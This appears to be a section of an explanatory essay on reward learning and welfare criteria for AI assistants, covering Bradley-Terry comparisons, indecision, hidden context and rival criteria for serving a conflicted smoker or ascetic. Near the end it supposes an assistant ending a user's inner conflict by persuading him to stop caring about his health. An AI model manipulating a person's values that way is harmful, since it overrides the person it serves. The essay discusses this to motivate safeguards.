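Rubrics can have this problem too. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) studies how chatbots should use what they remember about a user. In one version of its method, a language model compares two answers on 12 features, and logistic regression fits one weight per feature to people's choices. The weighted features are added into one number, so two important features that favor different answers can cancel out and give the same total as two features that don't matter.

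### Conflict and indifference

Flanigan and Si (2026) distinguish these two cases in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*. They model one person who is deciding how an automated rule should behave, such as a rule for allocating kidneys. The person has several priorities, each with a weight and a ranking of every possible rule from best to worst, with ties allowed. In this multiple-self model, all the selves are active at once and none is a temptation. Other methods instead infer alternating intentions from behaviour over time.

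In Flanigan and Si's main example, a runaway trolley will hit one of two groups, and the rule decides which group to spare. A person may want the rule to save as many people as possible but also to save their own family members. In each case, the model adds up the weighted evidence for each option separately. Bradley-Terry uses only the gap between the two sums, whereas Flanigan and Si also use the total of the two. A low total means the person is indifferent. If the total is high but the gap is a small fraction of it, the person is in conflict.

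Suppose the two priorities have equal weight, and each contributes 0.4 when it favours an option. The table uses two thresholds: 0.25 for the total, and 25% of the total for the gap.

| Options to spare | Evidence for each | Total | Gap | Person's state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 strangers or the person's mother | 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 | Conflict |
| A plastic bag or an old sandwich | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | Indifference |
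| 1,000 strangers or one stranger | 0.4 and 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | Clear preference |

Bradley-Terry predicts an even split in both of the first two rows.

Flanigan and Si prove that their model reduces to a standard score-based one under two restrictions. Each priority's evaluation of a case must not depend on what the rule does in other cases, and both thresholds must be zero, so that the person always leans one way. The weighted sum of the priorities then acts as a single reward function, just as taste and health combined into a single reward when the weight on health was constant.

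### Priorities that case-by-case questions miss

Some priorities concern the whole rule. Suppose a rule must give each of two gifts to either the person's relative or a stranger. The person's main priority, with a weight of 0.9, is that the relative and the stranger get one gift each. A rule scores 1 on this priority if it splits the gifts evenly and 0 otherwise. On a second priority, with a weight of 0.1, a rule's score is the share of gifts that goes to the relative.

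A person is asked whether a relative or a stranger should get the first of two gifts. Fairness favours the stranger if the second gift goes to the relative, and the relative if it goes to the stranger. Because the question doesn't specify who gets the second gift, these considerations cancel out, and only the priority the person gives to family affects the answer. The same happens when the question is about the second gift, so the learner infers that the relative should get both. By the person's own weights, that outcome is worth 0.1, while an even split is worth 0.95.

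Flanigan and Si prove that a learner cannot infer the weight on such a priority from unlimited comparisons of this kind, even if its model allows for one. The proof assumes that the person treats every way of handling the other cases the same. In practice, someone who had just given the first gift to the relative might give the second to the stranger, and a Bradley-Terry learner would treat that choice as noise.

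A priority that does affect the answers can still mislead the learner. Suppose the person's only priority is for the relative to get 60% of the gifts and the stranger 40%, and the penalty is the sum of squared deviations from those shares. The penalty is 0.02 if each gets one gift, 0.32 if the relative gets both, and 0.72 if the stranger gets both.

If the second gift goes to the stranger, giving the first to the relative lowers the penalty by 0.70. If the second goes to the relative, giving the first to the stranger lowers it by 0.30. A person who averages these two cases favours the relative by 0.20 for each gift. The learner again gives both gifts to the relative, although an even split has a much smaller penalty.

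For a dieter who wants a donut every other day, the answer to "donut or kale on Tuesday?" depends on what they ate on Monday. Similarly, someone who wants a chatbot to treat comparable users alike has a preference about many conversations, but a comparison usually covers only one.

### Answers from people who can't decide

People often seem undecided when they compare difficult cases. Flanigan and Si examined transcripts of interviews in which 20 people talked through three choices between kidney patients. Eighteen showed at least one sign of indecision, such as going back and forth or expressing discomfort, and eight did so on at least two of the three choices.

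To find out what happens when such people have to choose, Flanigan and Si simulated a person with five priorities, each favouring one feature of a candidate, such as age. In each case, the rule had to select one of five candidates. Every priority applied to each case separately, so any errors came from indecision and not from priorities about the whole rule. The learner asked which of two candidates the rule should select, using questions whose answers would reveal the most about the weights. It assumed Bradley-Terry choice throughout.

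The simulated person followed the Bradley-Terry model when they had a clear preference, and chose in one of three other ways when they were conflicted or indifferent. The researchers repeated the simulation with 40 sets of true weights and measured the loss, which is how much worse the learned rule's selections were than the best ones. The table gives the average loss as a share of the typical gap between the best and worst candidates, and the worst-case loss as a share of the largest such gap.

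| How the undecided person chooses | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| Flips a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Follows the most important priority that can decide alone | 1.1% | 17% |
| Picks the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The average losses were small, but the learned weights were off by 14 to 24% of the maximum possible error. When the person followed their most important priority, the learner overestimated that priority's weight by 0.13 on average. These errors matter if a designer wants to report what the person values, or if a single bad decision could do serious harm.

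Allowing the person to answer "undecided" prevents these distortions and can also reveal more about how they weigh their priorities. Suppose two priorities favor opposite options equally strongly before weighting, their weights sum to 1, and the person answers "undecided" when the weights differ by less than 0.4. If the answers contain no noise, "undecided" means that the first priority's weight is between 0.3 and 0.7, while a clear choice means that it is above 0.7 or below 0.3, depending on the option chosen. A forced choice would show only whether the weight is above or below 0.5.

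With both thresholds at 0.4, the learner that used "undecided" answers had an average loss of 0.03% after 25 questions. A learner that received forced answers had a loss of 1.2%, even though those answers followed Bradley-Terry exactly. A learner that dropped the undecided answers had a loss of 1.8%. Asking people to distinguish conflict from indifference made almost no difference to how fast the learner learned.

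These gains depend on simulated people who report indecision accurately, apart from some noise. Real people might say "undecided" to avoid thinking. The learner also chose its questions, and random questions might produce fewer useful reports of indecision. When the thresholds were very high, and the person was therefore undecided about most things, the learner with ideal forced answers did better.

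Researchers sometimes discard ties and slight preferences. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* collected 821 usable judgements, including 148 ties, but trained and tested its reward model on only the 291 that expressed a clear preference. It left out slight preferences because they were less consistent when people judged the same pair again. If Flanigan and Si are right, the discarded answers could have helped show how people weigh one feature against another.

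Flanigan and Si also suggest asking people to describe their priorities in words and then using comparisons to estimate the weights. This could help with the 60:40 priority, because the learner could use the description to interpret the answers. Learning the equal-split priority would still require questions about whole rules. The method would also have to translate each description into a ranking of rules, which Flanigan and Si leave to future work.

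### When the judge's state of mind is hidden

A person may have a clear preference each time and still give different answers on different days. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a judgement but isn't in the reward model's input, such as the judge's identity, the instructions they followed, or a passing state of mind.

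With enough data, a Bradley-Terry learner provably ranks options by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory. An option's Borda count is its probability of beating another option, averaged over all the other options. The proof assumes that every pair is compared equally often.

Suppose one person judges three answers to a medical question. They are alert 60% of the time and tired the rest, and always pick the answer worth more to them at that moment. When tired, they can't follow the detailed answer.

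| Answer | Utility when alert | Utility when tired | Average utility | Borda count | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed explanation | 10 | 0 | 6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Short summary | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.7 | 0.31 |
| Summary with filler | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | −1.24 |

The detailed explanation has by far the highest average utility, and it beats each of the other answers 60% of the time. But the learner ranks the short summary first, because the summary always beats the version with filler. The learner also predicts that the summary will beat the detailed explanation 58% of the time, when the true figure is 40%.

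If the developer removed the version with filler, the learner would put the detailed explanation first. The ranking therefore depends on which answers the developer includes and how often each pair appears. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) tested models that predict the results of actions. When the candidates came mostly from the model's own predictions instead of a uniform draw, the learned order differed from the Borda count in 107 of 153 conditions.

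A better formula could not solve the problem using comparisons alone. If the detailed explanation were worth 3 instead of 10 when the person is alert, every comparison would come out the same, but the explanation's average utility would be 1.8, less than the summary's 2. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from such data, however many comparisons it has. Using the average as the target also assumes that tired and alert judgements should both count, and whether they should is a question about welfare.

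The simpler approach of treating variation as noise gives the right order under some conditions. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, except for some unusual noise distributions, the learned order matches the order of average utilities if the hidden context adds independent noise with the same distribution to every option. Ordinary lapses of attention might roughly meet this condition, but the tiredness in the example does not, because it lowers the value of only one answer.

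Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a distribution of scores for each answer instead of one score. They tested this on comparisons in which some judges had looked for helpful answers and others for harmless ones, without telling the model which judgements were which. Differences between answers explained 53% of the variation in inferred utility, compared with 77% and 89% when they trained the model on each kind of judgement separately.

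The distributions also helped with prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The standard reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one on 25% of these prompts. Ranking answers by a pessimistic estimate from the distribution reduced this to 13%, and accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons fell only from 68% to 66%. But a distribution's width does not show why it is wide, and ranking by the pessimistic estimate is not always right. In the medical example, it would favour the short summary because the detailed explanation is sometimes worth nothing.

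### Asking the same person again

Repeated judgements show how much of the variation in preferences occurs within one person. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people judged the same pairs of chatbot answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They chose the same answer as before in 68% of 75 comparisons. Someone who independently picked one answer with probability 0.8 each time would also agree with themselves 68% of the time.

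Agreement was 59% when the first preference was slight and 74% when it was strong. This fits the Bradley-Terry model, which predicts more consistent choices when the gap in reward is larger. About a quarter of the strong preferences still did not recur. People may have had firm preferences that changed with their circumstances, but the sample is too small to tell.

A larger study found more stable answers but also signs of change over time. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people to choose between hypothetical kidney patients over three to five sessions. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, answers to a repeated case changed 6 to 20% of the time on average, and more often when the case involved more trade-offs.

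A person's answers could change because the two options have close scores, so the changes don't by themselves show that the person's values conflict. A better test would compare pairs with the same gap in score but different numbers of opposing features. The Bradley-Terry model predicts equally consistent answers across these pairs, whereas a person whose priorities conflict might change their answer more often when a pair has more opposing features.

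Keswani and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session. The further apart two sessions were, the less their models agreed. Independent noise around fixed preferences would not produce this drift. Some people appeared to consider fewer features as the study went on, and they may have either settled on a view or started taking a shortcut. The researchers argue that an AI system should follow changes that come from reflection and ignore those from fatigue, but that the two can't be told apart from choices alone.

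Giving people more time to judge might help distinguish haste from conflicting values. If haste causes the variation, people should become more consistent with more time, while someone torn between their mother and 1,000 strangers might remain torn. In Keswani and colleagues' study, longer response times went with less consistent answers. But participants set their own pace and probably spent longer on hard cases, so a proper test would have to assign response times at random.

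Rankings of three or more answers can also show conflicts that pairwise comparisons miss. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise comparisons cannot identify the hidden types in a group of judges, and that rankings of at least three options are necessary. The same reasoning applies to one person's moods. Suppose someone prefers longer answers half the time and shorter ones the other half. Every pair among a long, a medium and a short answer then splits evenly, as it would if the person were indifferent and chose at random. But the person with two moods never ranks the medium answer first, while an indifferent person does so a third of the time.

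## Which preferences should count

Suppose two assistants have the same correct model of a smoker. Both predict that he will light a cigarette after dinner on 80% of evenings, and that on Sunday mornings he will say he wants to quit. When he runs low on cigarettes, one assistant orders more and the other orders nicotine patches. Watching him for longer could not show which assistant is right, because both make the same predictions about what he will do.

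They differ in their welfare criterion, the rule that determines which of his conflicting preferences count as his good. A learner needs normative assumptions to infer rewards at all, and it needs another to choose this criterion after the inference is complete.

A second person helps to test the possible criteria. This person, the ascetic, refuses every dessert, holiday and idle evening. Suppose a two-reward model gives both people the same invented scores:

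| Way of living | System 2 | System 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Full restraint | 10 | 0 |
| Middle course: a few cigarettes, or an occasional treat | 7 | 6 |
| Full indulgence | 0 | 10 |

The smoker now follows the bottom row and the ascetic follows the top one. A criterion based only on the scores must select the same row for both, yet many people would want to help the smoker stop smoking and the ascetic relax.

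### The long-run self

The usual choice is to count a person's long-run preferences. These rank plans the same way at every date, and people sometimes pay for commitments that hold them to these preferences. By this standard, the assistant should help the smoker quit.

If an assistant serves the long-run self, its advice to an ascetic depends on what that self wants. Thaler and Shefrin's planner wants the doers to enjoy themselves over a lifetime, so a planner who denies them everything fails by its own standard. Beta-delta discounting can represent an ascetic with a β above 1. Suppose a holiday brings 10 units of pleasure now and 9 units of displeasure later, with δ = 1. At β = 1.2, the holiday is worth 10 − 1.2 × 9 = −0.8, so the ascetic stays at home. In the long-run view, which sets β to 1, it is worth 10 − 9 = 1, so the assistant should encourage it.

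System 2's reward function in Peysakhovich's model may instead give pleasure no value. If the designer treats that function as the person's true utility, no amount of restraint counts as excessive, and the assistant should even hide holiday brochures from the person because resisting them takes effort.

### The self at each date

An assistant could instead serve the self that is choosing now. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, give the argument for this view, which is that people may appreciate a reward properly only in the moment and think about it too intellectually from a distance. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, add that people who know their choices vary with context may still want others to respect those choices. Under Sugden's "opportunity criterion", others can do this without identifying the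 preferences behind the choices.

The smoker would then get patches on Sunday and cigarettes on Monday, and pay for both. More opportunity is also a doubtful benefit for someone who struggles to resist a packet on the table. The ascetic would get no help relaxing, because they choose restraint every day.

### What every choice agrees on

Bernheim and Rangel try not to take sides. They describe each decision by its options and by an "ancillary condition", a feature of the situation that may affect the choice but that an outside planner considers irrelevant to welfare. Examples include the date of the choice and the order of items on a menu. Option x is unambiguously better than y, written x P* y, if the person never chooses y when x is available.

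Suppose a dieter orders kale in advance, takes a donut at the counter, and never takes a stale biscuit when either of the others is on offer. P* ranks both kale and donuts above the biscuit, but it does not rank kale against donuts, because the dieter has chosen each when the other was available.

P* can never contain a cycle, however erratic the choices. Suppose it ranked kale above the donut, the donut above the biscuit and the biscuit above kale. Whatever the dieter chose from a menu of all three would contradict the ranking, because the option ranked above it was also available. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that P* ranks every pair that any rule could rank without overruling a choice.

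The smoker has chosen both to smoke and to quit, so P* does not rank either option above the other. It can still rank paying the lower of two prices for his usual brand above paying the higher one, if he never knowingly pays more.

P* has the opposite fault with the ascetic. The ascetic has always chosen restraint, so P* ranks restraint above every pleasure. A rule that required both systems to agree would give no ranking, because system 1 prefers the pleasures. Unanimity across choices and unanimity across systems coincide when each ancillary condition puts a different self in charge and every menu can occur under every condition. The ascetic's system 1 is never in charge, so it makes no choices for P* to count. If the ascetic freely ordered dessert on a single holiday, P* would no longer rank restraint above dessert.

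Bernheim and Rangel argue that asking the smoker which of his choices should count would not settle the matter. He would have to answer in advance, at a distance from the cigarette, and the dispute is about whether to trust choices made at a distance. Letting him choose how to resolve it would only raise the question of whether to trust that choice too.

They prefer to exclude some choices on evidence that the person misunderstood the options. For example, American visitors to Britain sometimes step into traffic after looking only to the left, but this doesn't mean they want to be hit. In earlier work on addiction, Bernheim and Rangel argued that repeated drug use makes the brain forecast rewards incorrectly when the user meets a cue associated with the drug. If the same is true of cigarettes, the assistant can disregard what the smoker chooses beside an open packet and rely on what he chooses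 elsewhere. This argument needs evidence that the forecast is faulty, and wanting a donut more when it is close is not evidence of that.

A second way to narrow the evidence is to count only choices that settle a whole plan at once, and to ignore plans made in stages. Bernheim and Rangel prove that, for a beta-delta discounter with an ordinary budget, the best plan is then the one the person would choose on the first date. With β = 0.7, δ = 1, logarithmic utility, no interest and ten periods, that plan spends 13.7% of the budget in the first period and 9.6% in each of the others. Present bias affects only the first period, so if that period is short, the plan is close to the long-run one.

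Similar reasoning would give the smoker a binding plan to smoke today and quit tomorrow. But an assistant that made a new plan every morning would put off quitting forever.

### Weights and bargains

Adding the two systems' scores gives totals of 10, 13 and 10, so equal weights favour the middle course for both people. If the weights sum to 1, full restraint scores highest only when system 2's weight is above two-thirds, and full indulgence only when that weight is below about 0.36. A weighted sum has the advantage that every preference counts for something.

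However, the two scores have no common unit. Doubling system 1's scores changes the totals to 10, 19 and 20, with full indulgence now highest. As with Peysakhovich's learner, behaviour does not determine the scale. A designer could use whatever weights best predict the person's choices, but then everything the person already does, apart from random slips, would satisfy the criterion.

Bargaining theory avoids the problem of units. In John Nash's solution, the two sides pick the option that maximises the product of their gains over a fallback, which is what they get if they fail to agree. Doubling one side's scores doubles every product, so the choice stays the same. Suppose the fallback is a coin toss between full restraint and full indulgence, worth 5 to each system on average. The middle course brings gains of 2 and 1, while either extreme leaves one system worse off than the coin toss,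 so the solution is the middle course.

The result of bargaining depends on the fallback, which is what happens if the two systems don't agree. If the fallback is how the person lives now, no option is better for both systems, so the smoker keeps smoking and the ascetic keeps refusing. Bargaining also favors whichever system has less to lose from a deadlock, so a craving may have a strong influence because it is very hard to outlast, even if it matters little to the person's life.

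### The person's own verdict

The assistant could also ask each person, when they are calm and know the facts, what help they would endorse. Unlike a formula applied to the scores, this can distinguish the two cases. The smoker may say that he would miss nothing about cigarettes except the relief from craving them. The ascetic may say that life has become joyless. But if the ascetic values the discipline for religious reasons, the assistant should leave them alone.

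But system 2 does the reflecting, so the ascetic's planner may simply be endorsing its own preferences. What a person endorses on reflection can also change with the setting. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *‘On the Econ within’*, describe Joe, who chooses cake in a cafeteria and regrets it in front of a mirror. Joe thinks resoluteness is a virtue, but also that people can follow their resolutions too slavishly. At the counter he decides that this is a moment for spontaneity, and at the mirror he decides that it was not. Asking which Joe is the true one may not help, because his idea of his true self may also depend on the setting.

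| Criterion | Help for the smoker | Help for the ascetic |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run self that values pleasure | Quit | Enjoy more |
| System 2's own reward | Quit | Keep refusing |
| Self at each date | Patches on Sunday, cigarettes on Monday | Keep refusing |
| P*, counting every choice | No ranking | Keep refusing |
| P*, ignoring choices made near cues | Quit, if he chooses that elsewhere | Keep refusing |
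| Equal weights, or a bargain with a coin toss as fallback | Cut down | An occasional treat |
| Bargain with the present as fallback | No change | No change |
| Considered verdict | Depends on the answer | Depends on the answer |

### The inner rational agent

Several of these criteria assume that consistent preferences lie beneath the inconsistent choices. Infante and colleagues call the attempt to recover them "preference purification". An economist treats inconsistent choices as mistakes, works out what the person would have chosen without them, and treats that as what is good for the person. Infante and colleagues argue that this approach models a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and that psychology gives no reason to think such an agent exists.

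We can know that two choices conflict without knowing which one is wrong. In an experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, students who had just received a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to sell it, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued the mug at $3.12. The difference looks irrational, but it doesn't show whether the first price was too high or the second too low.

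Infante and colleagues support this point with a thought experiment. Joe chooses cake or fruit depending on which the cafeteria displays more prominently. SuperReasoner has Joe's feelings, but also Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. He knows exactly how much each food would affect his health and how much he would enjoy it, but he still may not be able to calculate how much health a given pleasure is worth. If his reasons don't settle which food to choose, he makes no error by taking whichever is displayed more prominently. Correcting every error in Joe's reasoning may therefore not make his choices consistent.

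The same objection applies to single-reward learners that correct for biases, such as Evans and colleagues' model. Correcting for false beliefs is easier to defend. Someone who walks to a closed noodle shop has made a mistake by any standard, as has someone who pays more for identical electricity, an example that Infante and colleagues accept. Correcting for discounting is harder to defend, because calling discounting an error assumes that the long-run weights are the right ones.

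The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that purification needs no inner agent. He argued that if Joe generally cares about his health and deeply regrets his sugar binges, those ordinary facts show that he prefers fruit. Infante and colleagues answered that Joe could also regret having to eat fruit, for instance if he reached the cafeteria counter with too little money for the cake. To count only the regret Joe feels at the mirror, Hausman would have to assume that Joe's judgement is sound there and faulty at the counter.

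Another defence avoids claims about hidden mental processes by defining the purified preference as the one Joe would have if his goals, beliefs and choices were made consistent with as little change as possible. This definition needs no inner agent, but Joe could become consistent either by giving up cake or by caring less about his waistline. If both changes are equally small, the definition does not determine which preference is the purified one.

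Infante and colleagues would accept a more modest practice, which they call regularisation. A doctor treating an unconscious patient may have to fit a consistent model to inconsistent survey answers because a decision cannot wait. The doctor need not believe the model describes what the patient really wanted. A designer could likewise treat an inferred reward function as something the assistant needs in order to plan. But the assistant could not then justify overriding someone by appealing to what they "really" want.

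### Whether system 2 escapes the objection

Two-reward models avoid part of the criticism because they treat the smoker's craving as a real want rather than a failure of reasoning. But a designer who declares system 2's reward to be the person's true utility reintroduces the inner agent by assuming that slow thinking produces a complete and stable set of preferences.

Infante and colleagues doubt that assumption even if the mind does have two systems. Fast, automatic processes evolved first, so they should be able to guide behaviour reasonably well on their own. Slow thinking evolved later and may mainly support them when they run into difficulty. There is no guarantee that it could guide behaviour by itself, or that it could settle every choice between cake and fruit.

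They do call two-system models "perhaps reasonable" for drug users who repeatedly try and fail to quit, and for former users who avoid places that might tempt them. They are more sceptical about everyday inconsistency, and doubt Fudenberg and Levine's suggestion that students refuse small gambles in the laboratory because they deliberately carry little cash. The smoker is therefore the strongest case for giving system 2 authority, because he has tried to quit, he takes precautions, and there may be evidence that cues distort his choices. The case is weaker for the dieter, and weaker still for the ascetic, whose slow thinking may itself be the source of the trouble.

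### Proposals from AI alignment

AI alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems act on human values, face the same choice. Stuart Armstrong, whose theorem with Mindermann ruled out inferring preferences from behaviour and simplicity alone, has proposed assembling a utility function from "partial preferences". These are the small comparisons people make in their mental models, as when the smoker imagines climbing the stairs without coughing. The method weights each comparison and uses meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences, to help resolve conflicts. The smoker's wish not to crave cigarettes would reduce the weight of the craving, so the assistant would help him quit. The ascetic's disapproval of pleasure would likewise reduce the weight of pleasure, unless other meta-preferences opposed it.

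Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, thinks that utility functions may suit the parts of a mind better than the whole. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. Over many rounds, two players with clear preferences can produce a series of results that would make no sense as one person's choices. Kulveit suggests that, other things being equal, it is safer to align AI with people who are already at peace with themselves. On this view, an assistant might help the smoker reach a settlement between his craving and his plans before acting for either. It would still need some way to judge whether a settlement is fair, for which it could use a fallback like the one in the bargaining example.

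Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward learning for narrow tasks in which people are willing to weigh their values on one scale. For a general assistant, they argue that preferences change too much with time and context to serve as the goal. The system should instead meet a standard for good assistants, negotiated by the people it affects. A shopping service might then fill the smoker's order, while a health coach he had hired to help him quit would remind him of his plan. The proposal does not specify what a good assistant should do for an employer who gives contradictory orders. But people can debate a rule for assistants openly, which is harder to do with a weight inside a learned model.

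A recent proposal treats preferences as layers. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, distinguish short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values. They argue that AI systems inevitably shape all four, so designers should limit how a system may change people as well as what it does for them. Their assistant tries to improve its estimate of the person's well-being, subject to five requirements:

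- The conflict between the layers, added up over time, must stay below a set limit.
- The person must not strongly reject the course of events when looking back at the end.
- The system may move the person's preferences only so far from where they would otherwise have gone.
- It must not make the person's factual beliefs less accurate.
- When it is unsure what the person wants, it should keep their options open.

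The first requirement would be easy to abuse on its own. An assistant could end the smoker's inner conflict by persuading him to stop caring about his lungs. The second requirement would not prevent this, since he might later be content with the change. His protection therefore has to come largely from the limit on influence and the rule about beliefs.

The limit on influence can also prevent the assistant from helping. Kanwal and Tran compare the person's preferences at each date with those they would have had under a baseline policy, and cap the distance between the two. Suppose the baseline is no intervention, under which the smoker would smoke on 80% of evenings for years. If the designer measures distance by the change in that percentage and caps it at 10 points, the assistant can never help him cut down to less than 70%. A second cap, on the distance added up over time, would eventually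 rule out even that reduction.

Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate for addiction. They find a related weakness in an earlier rule by Carroll and colleagues, under which a policy is acceptable only if it is at least as good as inaction according to every preference the person might come to have. Inaction always satisfies this rule, so following it would often mean doing nothing. Kanwal and Tran leave the choice of baseline to the designer, who could compare the smoker with someone receiving ordinary medical help to quit. For the ascetic, the designer would first have to decide whether there was anything to treat.
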